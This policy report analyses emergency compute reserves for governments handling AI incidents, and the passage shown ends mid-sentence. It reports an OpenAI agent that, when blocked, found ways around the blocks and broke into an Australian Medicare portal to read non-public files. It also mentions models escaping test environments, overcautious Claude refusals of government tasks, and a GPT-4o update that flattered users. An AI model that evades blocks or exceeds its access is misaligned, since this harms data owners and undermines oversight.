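# Emergency computing reserves and standby cloud contracts for government response to AI incidents

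## What an emergency computing reserve is

An emergency computing reserve is computing capacity that a government owns, or has arranged in advance to rent, so that it can respond to an AI incident. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, someone uses an AI system to cause such harm, or an AI system that people depend on fails. Most proposals for such reserves were written with war, espionage or natural disaster in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to AI incidents.

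If a government needed several thousand AI chips within a day of an AI emergency, buying them would be too slow. The chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling, and Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, estimates that a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months. The government could rent chips from a cloud company, which hires out the computers in its data centres, but only if the company had some free. Aethir's *Beyond the Chip* puts the wait for emergency access at three to six months, though Aethir sells such capacity and has an interest in the answer. Late in 2026 the market looked looser, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden overhang of supply. Yet *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, gives a 28% rise between May and November in the rent of one leading chip, the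 B200. Both can be true if the surplus is only weeks old. In a glut a government could simply rent what it needed on the day, so the case for a reserve rests partly on nobody knowing whether chips will be plentiful or scarce when an emergency happens.

### Chips, weights and tokens

These chips are accelerators, which manufacturers build for the huge numbers of simple calculations that AI requires. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 and the newer B200 from its Blackwell generation. Accelerators are useful only when installed in a suitable data centre. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip needs one with enormous electrical power and specialised liquid cooling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. "Compute" therefore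 means the chips together with the power, cooling, networks and staff that run them.

Developers use compute for training, in which they feed a model vast amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, in which they or their customers run the finished model to get answers. Xing treats training as a one-off cost and inference as a running expense, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that inference made up over 60% of the major providers' computation by early 2025. Emergency work is mostly inference, so it needs chips for as long as the emergency lasts, and nobody knows at the start how long that will be.

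Providers count and price inference in tokens, units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. A crisis can multiply the number of tokens used quickly. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, daily volume on the US military's Maven targeting system rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, during Operation Epic Fury. It peaked at 20 billion tokens a day, or roughly 15 billion words. A civilian AI incident might produce a much smaller jump than this wartime one, but the figures show that ordinary use is a poor guide to emergency use.

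Model weights are the learned numbers that training produces, and nobody can run a model or inspect its internals without them. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough compute can run these open-weight models. For other models, a government needs the developer's cooperation or some legal power over the developer, however large its computing reserve is.

Some emergency work may also require secrecy. Intelligence agencies run AI on classified clouds, which are data centres physically separate from public networks and approved for secret work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial data centres to this standard. Even with funding, the agencies faced a significant delay before their providers could build classified facilities for the newest chips. They could do some work on unclassified networks instead, at the risk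 of exposing secrets. The security needed in an AI incident depends on the incident. A government tracing a fault in a benefits chatbot could probably use an ordinary commercial data centre, but a government holding a copy of a dangerous model's weights would want security much closer to that of a classified facility.

### What governments would use it for

A real incident in June 2026 involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked, but it found ways around the blocks and got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote files to a server.

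Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. According to OpenAI's notification, the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics.

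A computing reserve would not have helped for the first twelve weeks, because the government did not know about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Albanese then announced an investigation, which involved forensic work on Australian systems. Such work needs few or no accelerators.

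But to find out whether the same agent would break into other portals, and how often, the investigators would have had to run it again many times against copies of those portals. Examining a model that misbehaves is the first use of emergency compute. The government needs the model's weights and enough chips to run them, unless it is willing to let the developer do the testing and report the results.

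Emergency compute can also run defensive systems. For example, criminals might obtain a model that finds flaws in the control software of water utilities and begin to use it. Even if the government had a defensive model of similar skill, getting ahead of them would mean running it over the software of several hundred utilities, checking the proposed repairs and watching the networks for intruders, all within days. The supply of chips may well limit how quickly the government could do this. The timetable in this example is more hypothetical than the capability. The Philadelphia Inquirer described Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, as so good at finding and exploiting security bugs that only a few agencies, banks and other firms received it at first.

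The remaining use of a reserve is to replace an AI service that its provider or a government has withdrawn. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, came close to needing this in 2026. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat, which could have ended the agency's use of its models. The newest versions of ChatGPT could not replace them because they required Nvidia's superchip, and the agencies' classified networks did not have enough of those chips. Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House chief of staff authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model as a way around the shortage.

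That example comes from espionage, where the classified cloud makes every substitution harder. A tax office or a hospital could move to another provider's commercial data centre if it had room. Most failures are also milder than a withdrawal. The OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records errors and blank responses for users around the world on 23 June 2026. A reserve that takes a day to start would not help with such a fault if the provider repaired it within hours.

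### Four sources of capacity

A government can get the compute from four places:

- An owned reserve is compute that the government owns or controls all year and can turn to emergency use.
- A pooled reserve brings existing machines of agencies, universities and firms under one office in an emergency, as the White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) proposed, drawing on a consortium that had done this for COVID-19 research in 2020.
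- Under a standby contract, a cloud company agrees in advance to supply capacity on demand at set terms, often in return for a retainer, a regular payment that the government owes whether or not it uses the capacity.
- Compelled capacity comes from a legal order that puts the government ahead of a provider's other customers.

Writers use "reserve" loosely. The "Strategic Compute Reserve" that SCSP describes, for instance, is a set of agreements with commercial data centres, which this report would call standby contracts. Others use nearly the same phrase for state-owned machines.

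### The comparison with oil

On 26 May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for what the company calls strategic compute. Lehane (2026) defined this as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the United States stores in case supply is disrupted. According to Aethir, the government drew on that reserve during the Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lehane acknowledged "that there are distinctions" between the two but did not name them. At least three matter, and not all of them weaken the case for a computing reserve.

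The largest difference is that nobody can store compute. Oil can be kept for years and masks until they expire, but an hour of unused chip time is lost. Xing classes cloud compute as non-storable, along with electricity, and *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) also names electricity as the closest parallel. That paper is about people who rent out their idle home devices for a few hours, but the same applies to data centres.

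$N$ chips running for $t$ hours supply $N \times t$ chip-hours. In an emergency, $t$ starts at activation, the formal decision to turn the reserve to emergency use. A thousand chips supply 24,000 chip-hours on the first day of the crisis, whether they have waited for a year or came into service the night before. The 8.76 million chip-hours of the waiting year add nothing to that supply. The compute futures that the exchange operator CME Group announced in 2026 also measure compute in chip-hours, with a contract of 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for one month, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) explains.

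The waste has a price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that figure for an H100 in mid-October, so a thousand idle H100s would forgo about $24 million of rent in a year. For the B200, the $9.52 an hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) brings the loss to about $83 million. (The H100 figure comes from an index of actual transactions and the B200 figure is an implied price, so the two are only roughly comparable.)

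Planners therefore have to decide how many chips the government must be able to run at once, rather than how much compute to store. An oil reserve has a volume and a maximum rate at which the government can pump it out, but a compute reserve has only a rate. Advocates of reserves could put more emphasis on the fact that compute, unlike oil, doesn't run out with use. A thousand chips deliver as much in the tenth month of an emergency as on the first day, as long as they have power and staff to run them.

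A government can stockpile only what goes into compute. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI asked in October 2025 for a strategic reserve of the raw materials for AI systems. The comparison with oil works well for these materials, but they would be little help to a government that needs compute by the next morning.

A computing reserve also ages faster than an oil reserve. Old crude will still do for a refinery, but Nvidia releases a new chip about once a year. Chips do not lose market value steadily. In the same late-November week in which the B200's price rose, EconoTimes also recorded gains for the older H100 and H200, since people will rent almost anything in a tight market. The more serious problem for an emergency reserve is that old chips may not run new models at all, as the spy agencies found with ChatGPT, though Mythos shows that this does not happen with every model. A government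 that bought its chips once and never replaced them might find three or four years later that its reserve could run only older models. Lehane seems to allow for this in asking for compute that is "refreshable", which means that the government would have to keep spending after the initial purchase.

The third difference favours compute, because accelerators can do useful work while they wait, whereas oil in a cavern does nothing until somebody needs it. Lehane gives the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US government weapons and research laboratory, where scientists used an OpenAI model for national security research. If the work is worth as much as the rent, the $24 million above is not a loss. But when the reserve is activated, somebody has to stop the ordinary work so that emergency work can run, which is called preemption. The more valuable the ordinary work has become,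 the more its users will resist. Venado is evidence that a government machine can run a leading company's model securely, but not that anyone could clear the machine of other work overnight.

The comparison with petroleum supports part of Lehane's argument. It is a fair argument for paying in advance, because models improve within months and new compute takes longer than that to build. But it does not support the idea that a government that starts stockpiling early will have more compute in an emergency.

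*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to both oil and steel production capacity. Steel capacity is much more similar and may be a better guide, because a mill cannot save up its idle hours either, and what matters in an emergency is who can direct it. For military use, Carroll (2026), a US Space Force major, and SCSP both point instead to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the Pentagon call on commercial airliners in a crisis without owning them. The airlines keep their aircraft busy and replace them as they age, which avoids both idleness and obsolescence. This arrangement should suit AI incidents at least as well as war, since much of the work would not need a classified cloud. For secret work, however, an agreement to supply chips is not enough, and the proposal SCSP describes would have the data centres secured and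 certified in peacetime.

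## Computing needed to examine a misbehaving model or defend against an attack

Examining one misbehaving model might take a single server or several thousand accelerators, depending mainly on how rare the misbehaviour is, because rarer misbehaviour takes many more tests to find. Defending thousands of organisations takes more compute in total, but little for each one. Both jobs also require a suitable model, which may be harder for a government to get than the chips.

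### Getting the model and loading it

Investigators who want to re-run an agent like the one that got into the Medicare portal must first obtain its weights or persuade the developer to host the tests. If the developer hosts the tests, the government needs no accelerators of its own, but investigators have to trust the developer to provide the version that misbehaved, with the same safeguard settings as during the incident.

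A government that gets a model's weights would still want the developer's records and tests. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring everything the model does during a task, including its written reasoning, and running alignment tests that can block a model before employees use it. Outsiders would need a long time to rebuild all this.

The investigators then load the model on an isolated system, since models under test have reached real systems before (three times in the case of Anthropic's Claude, according to Anthropic's *Security*). The weights have to fit in the combined memory of the chips, which gives a floor on the number of chips:

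$$\text{minimum chips} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{memory per chip}}, \text{ rounded up}$$

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). To hold it, the government needs at least six accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, or eleven if the developer stores each parameter in two bytes. With older H100s, which have 80 GB each, the one-byte version needs thirteen.

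Six chips would leave only 152 GB free for the model's working memory. A running model stores intermediate results for all the text it is handling, so it needs more memory as tasks get longer and as more of them run at once. A common server design has eight chips, which would leave 536 GB, so one such server is a reasonable minimum for a model of this size. However, developers of closed models often keep the parameter count private, so a government may not know its minimum until the developer provides that count.

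### Reproducing the behaviour

To reproduce what happened, the investigators need both the model and the software that surrounded it, with the same instructions, tools and permissions. In the Australian case, somebody would also have to build the replica of the portal, with the same flaw but invented data. This could take days of skilled work while the chips sit mostly idle. If the developer kept a full record of the original run, the investigators can save some time by restarting the model from just before it misbehaved.

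Once they have a working setup, they run it many times to find out how often the behaviour occurs and what sets it off. This is the step that can need a lot of compute:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{runs} \times \text{tokens per run}}{\text{tokens per chip per hour}}$$

The best current figures for a long agent task come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests leading AI models. In December 2026 it described how OpenAI's models had broken into a simulated company network. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

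The remaining number, tokens per chip per hour, is harder to find for a closed model, but we can estimate it roughly from the price. At the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour, $168 would pay for a B200 for about 17.65 hours. If the whole price went on renting chips, each chip handled about 4.1 million tokens an hour, or 1,150 a second. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. OpenAI's price presumably covers more than chips, so the run would have used fewer of them. But a company serving thousands of customers at once can keep its chips much busier than a small team of investigators can.

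At that rate, one server can run a modest campaign. When AISI compared models on an easier simulated network, it gave each one ten runs with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. That comes to at most a billion tokens per model, which would take about 30 hours on eight B200s.

But ten runs reveal only common behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To get that chance below 5%, the investigators need roughly $3/p$ runs. With runs as long as AISI's, the requirements are as follows:

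| How often the model misbehaves | Runs needed | Tokens | Cost at $168 a run | B200s needed for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 300 | 22 billion | $50,000 | 32 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 3,000 | 219 billion | $504,000 | 315 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.2 trillion | $5 million | 3,150 |

Most examinations would probably need less compute than this. Many kinds of misbehaviour appear within a short task, and a test of one million tokens needs about a seventieth as much. Starting from the middle of a recorded run also saves tokens. A few hundred chips for a week therefore seems generous for examining one model, unless the behaviour is very rare.

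No plausible reserve would be large enough to find very rare behaviour. To find something that happens once in a million runs, investigators would need three million runs, costing about $500 million. For behaviour this rare, the developer's records of past runs, like those in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach, would help far more than extra chips.

Extra chips also can't do much to shorten a single run, because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last. A government with ten thousand chips could start all its runs at once, but it would still wait about 15 hours for the median run to finish, and longer for the slow ones. With the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours. Ministers who want an answer the same afternoon will have to rely on short tests.

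### Looking inside the model and testing a fix

Researchers who have the model's weights can also record its internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, and look for signs of what led to the misbehaviour. This takes little more computation than an ordinary run but produces a lot of data. A model with 100 layers, each passing on 10,000 two-byte numbers, produces 2 megabytes per token, so a complete recording of a 73-million-token run could fill 146 terabytes. Investigators would do better to record only the moments around the misbehaviour. They also need software that can make such recordings and people who can interpret them, and a government is more likely to run short of such people than of chips.

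A fix may require no training. If the agent had a permission it should never have had, its operator can remove it. Changing the model's behaviour takes more computing. Ordinary full retraining needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to hold the corrections and running averages as well as the weights. For a trillion parameters, that is 16,000 GB, or at least 84 chips with 192 GB each. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory. In most cases, the government could leave the retraining to the developer and check the result.

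Checking a fix takes as much compute as the original test batch. If the model misbehaved once in 1,000 runs before the fix, investigators need about 3,000 clean runs afterwards to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen below that level. If the fix fails, they have to repeat the whole batch for the next attempt. A planner who budgets only for finding the fault will therefore request at most half the compute needed.

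### Enough chips but no working model

A government could have all the chips listed in the table and still be unable to start, most obviously because it lacks the model's weights. A company may refuse to hand them over, or may agree only after weeks of negotiation about security. Even with the file, the government may also need a decryption key. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has added encryption to its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. Only open-weight models avoid these problems.

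A second obstacle is the developer's private serving software, which divides the model between chips, groups requests and stores results for reuse. AISI's bill gives some idea of how much this software matters. Futurum Group lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, 73.1 million tokens would cost at least $731, but GPT-6.2's median run cost $168. The more likely explanation for much of the gap is that an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers usually charge far less for text whose results they have stored, though GPT-6.2 may also be a cheaper model. A government using simpler software would have to recompute those results, and might need several times as many chips for the same examination.

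The reserve may also have the wrong kind of chips. Developers tune their software to particular hardware, and code written for Google's or Amazon's accelerators will not run on Nvidia's until engineers adapt it. The American spy agencies had a milder form of this problem with ChatGPT, because their chips came from the right manufacturer but were the wrong generation. The Los Alamos supercomputer in Lehane's letter could run OpenAI's o3 because the company and the laboratory had prepared for it together. A government could ask each major developer to prepare a version of its software for the reserve and test it once a year, perhaps at a permanent facility like the CAISI+ proposed in the United States. This would cost little compared with the chips, and without it much of the money spent on them could be wasted.

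### What one capable run costs

The compute needed for defence is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full account of what it takes to protect a country's software. AISI's December test measured attacks, but it is still useful because an organisation can use a model to attack its own network and find the weak points, just as it can hire people to do so.

The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI had not deliberately left them a way in. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation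 of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is much better protected than that network.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. (The five hours must refer to something other than the median run.) GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The price of a successful run fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so any budget for this kind of work will soon be out of date.

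Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zorz adds that the network had automated protection but no security team watching it, that one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. These conditions matter less to a defender testing its own network, who can give the model access and need not hide, except for the network's small size, which matters just as much.

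One such run at each of 10,000 organisations would cost a government $1.68 million. The runs would use 731 billion tokens, about 37 times what the US military's Maven system used on its busiest day in wartime. At the throughput estimated above, about 1,050 B200s could finish them in a week. Ten runs at each organisation would cost $16.8 million and need 10,500 chips for the week.

These estimates depend heavily on how much larger real networks are than Zero Energy. If a typical hospital or water company needed a hundred times as many tokens, one run each would cost $168 million and occupy about 105,000 B200s for a week. A government could hardly expect to find that many chips without arranging for them beforehand. There is little evidence yet on which multiple is right. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that the British government has been trying frontier models in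 its own cyber defence partly because tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real ones.

Monitoring for intruders could easily use more compute than looking for flaws, because it is continuous. If a monitoring agent used compute at the same rate as GPT-6.2 did in its attack, it would cost about $262 a day. For 10,000 organisations, that is $79 million a month and a little over 11,000 B200s in constant use. These figures are probably too high, since a small, cheap model could read most of the network records and pass only suspicious activity to the expensive one. Even at a tenth of the price, though, a month of monitoring would cost more than four times as much as testing every organisation once for flaws.

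### What Project Glasswing and Daybreak provide

So far, defenders have mostly relied on AI companies for help and have not needed chips of their own. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview on important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The company added about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and that Anthropic thinks the true effect is much larger because only some partners answered its survey.

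Anthropic's generally available models block most security work because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Security teams that pass a check can now apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Hacker News reports that on a benchmark of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for users outside the programme and 46 for users with the basic "Defense Access". At the second level, which covers authorised attacks on one's own systems, it blocked none and completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. A government team that wanted to run a test like AISI's on real hospitals would therefore need the second level, and it should apply well before an emergency.

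OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That would pay for almost six million runs at $168 each, though much of the money will go on people and training. Lehane's letter also describes Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives OpenAI's most advanced security models to bodies with verified defensive duties, including governments and companies. Later in September OpenAI offered Ukraine's government tools to find flaws in civilian systems and to develop and test repairs. Ukraine is at war, and a company might be slower to help a country after an ordinary AI incident, but hospitals and power companies need much the same help in either case.

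### Whether access, compute or repair is the tighter limit

Lehane argues that defenders need both the strongest models and secure compute to run them on. The events of 2026 suggest that access to the models was the tighter limit at first. In April Anthropic allowed only about 40 organisations to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The NSA was one of them, and its British counterparts had access through AISI. Other American agencies, including civilian departments responsible for the power grid and the financial system, were still asking whether they could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. More chips would not have helped these agencies, because they were waiting for Anthropic and the White House to agree on terms, and the White House objected to expanding access more widely.

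A government that has chips but no agreement can fall back on an open-weight model. On AISI's easier network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. A model half a year behind can still find many flaws, and the government could run it on a closed network without anyone's permission. But it might miss the flaws that a newer model would exploit. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's successor got through Zero Energy every time, though GPT-5.6 Sol never had.

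By autumn access had become easier, and repairs were falling behind. Anthropic had written in May that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. The security firm VulnCheck later measured this gap for open-source software, whose code anyone can use and inspect. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger had 37,966 findings by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. In the preceding two months the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings were wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor.

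VulnCheck's figures probably make the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. The ledger also seems to lag, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A later count, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), has 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, which is still only about one in eight.

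The 18,000 in that title are problems in Anthropic's own systems, which the company could repair without persuading anyone else. Large, well-staffed projects can also move fast. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Repairs are slower for software maintained by a handful of volunteers and for equipment that an operator cannot take offline. A government could use compute to write and test these repairs, but AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, and somebody still has to approve and install them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an NCSC official's more general warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

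For ordinary civilian defence, a government would gain more from signed access agreements and extra engineers than from a large stock of accelerators. About a thousand B200s for a week is a small part of what a big AI company runs, and under Glasswing or Daybreak the company supplies them. Compute becomes the tighter limit when the government can't use the company's machines, either because the work is secret or because the company's own model or data centres are part of the incident. It could also become the tighter limit if tens of thousands of organisations in many countries asked for help in the same week, because the company would have to choose whom to serve first.

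## Computing needed to replace an AI service that is withdrawn

A government may lose an AI service because someone finds the model unsafe, the government has a dispute with the supplier, the provider has an outage, or an attack or accident destroys the data centre. The chips that ran the service usually survive, since only the destruction of the data centre removes them permanently. In the other cases, the agency more often lacks a tested substitute, or permission to use one, than chips. If it does need new chips, a few hundred would probably replace even a very busy service, though that estimate depends heavily on how fast each chip works.

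### When the model goes and the chips stay

The operator of an unsafe model can stop it and load another on the same machines. The quickest substitute is often the previous version, if it doesn't have the same fault. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users too much and went back to the earlier version within days. The agency would need extra chips only if the substitute were slower or larger, or if investigators wanted to keep the faulty model running for tests.

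Withdrawing an AI service frees the chips that ran it, but the government may not be able to use them. An agency that rents machines and installs a model on them keeps the machines when the model is withdrawn. If the agency instead pays a provider by the token, the provider keeps the chips and can give them to other customers, so the agency's next supplier has to find its own capacity.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best example of a quarrel with a supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain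 risk, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these dates and what the agencies did next.

Many civilian agencies switched Claude off within days. The General Services Administration, which offers AI models to other agencies through a shared platform, announced on the first day that it was suspending all of Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used them. On 2 March, three days after the president's post, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential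 alternatives", which would have been better done before the order came.

None of this destroyed any chips, and a computing reserve would have made little difference for most of these agencies. The NSA was an exception, because it lacked the chips to run the newest ChatGPT and so kept using Anthropic's model. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Other contractors didn't know what the rules required. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

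The district court accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A customer in this position keeps a working model that slowly goes out of date. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reported that by April, after the court had temporarily blocked the ban, the Pentagon was still using Claude on its old terms but without the latest updates. OpenAI and Google had meanwhile signed agreements for classified use. If an agency instead reaches a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can close its account the same day.

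A model can also keep running but refuse a particular task. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, on realising how much the department depended on Claude: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The district court traced refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version instead of the government version, and found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Extra chips would not have helped with these refusals, but rehearsing the emergency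 tasks might have revealed them.

The courts have not settled the dispute. The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August, and in September the appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Both rulings stood at that point, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dispute was about military contracts, but an agency responding to an AI incident would also have to find its dependencies and test a substitute. It would probably have less time, because six months would be too long to keep using a model that had just proved dangerous.

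### When the machines fail

In an ordinary outage the chips are intact but customers can't reach them. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Northern Virginia, in the system that looks up network addresses for one of Amazon's databases, disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, for about 15 hours. Companies in many countries depended on that region. For several hours customers had trouble starting new servers there, so an agency that planned to rent replacement machines in the same region could not have relied on getting them. For an outage this short, the fallback has to be running already, in another region or with another company. Otherwise staff have to do the work by hand until the service returns.

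The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were much worse. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, in what the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up, which works well if one zone has a fire or a power cut. But according to Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026), the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, and customers who had spread their systems over several zones still lost service. In April Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole Bahrain region went offline.

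Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, recovered by switching to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). The news site EnterpriseAM also moved its website to another region and restored missing data by hand from its local systems. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank took 48 hours to restore its digital services, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026), but it did not give a cause for the disruption.

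Some customers had backup options they could not legally use. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country, and Christian describes organisations that had to wait through the outage for this reason. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), published nine days after the attack, reports that the UAE's central bank eventually gave banks short-term permission to use data centres abroad. Other governments could draft such permissions in advance at almost no cost.

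Six months later, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the company planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. According to AWS's statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. A government replacing a destroyed data centre should therefore plan to run its services elsewhere for a year or more.

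This evidence comes from a war, and mostly from ordinary services such as payments and food delivery, which don't need accelerators. An AI service might have had more trouble finding replacement capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* warned that chip shortages could also slow the repairs. An AI incident is unlikely to involve drones, but a capable model could help someone wreck a data centre through its network. The American Security Project notes that hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed in 2024 to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russia's military and by energy and telecommunications companies.

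A copy of the model is the easiest part to protect, because even a trillion-parameter model fits on a single large disk. The agency's own records, instructions and software change every day, so they need regular backups in another region. Without those backups, a replacement model would run but lack the material it needs to do the agency's work.

### How many accelerators a replacement needs

The number of chips depends on how many tokens the service handles at its busiest and how many each chip can process:

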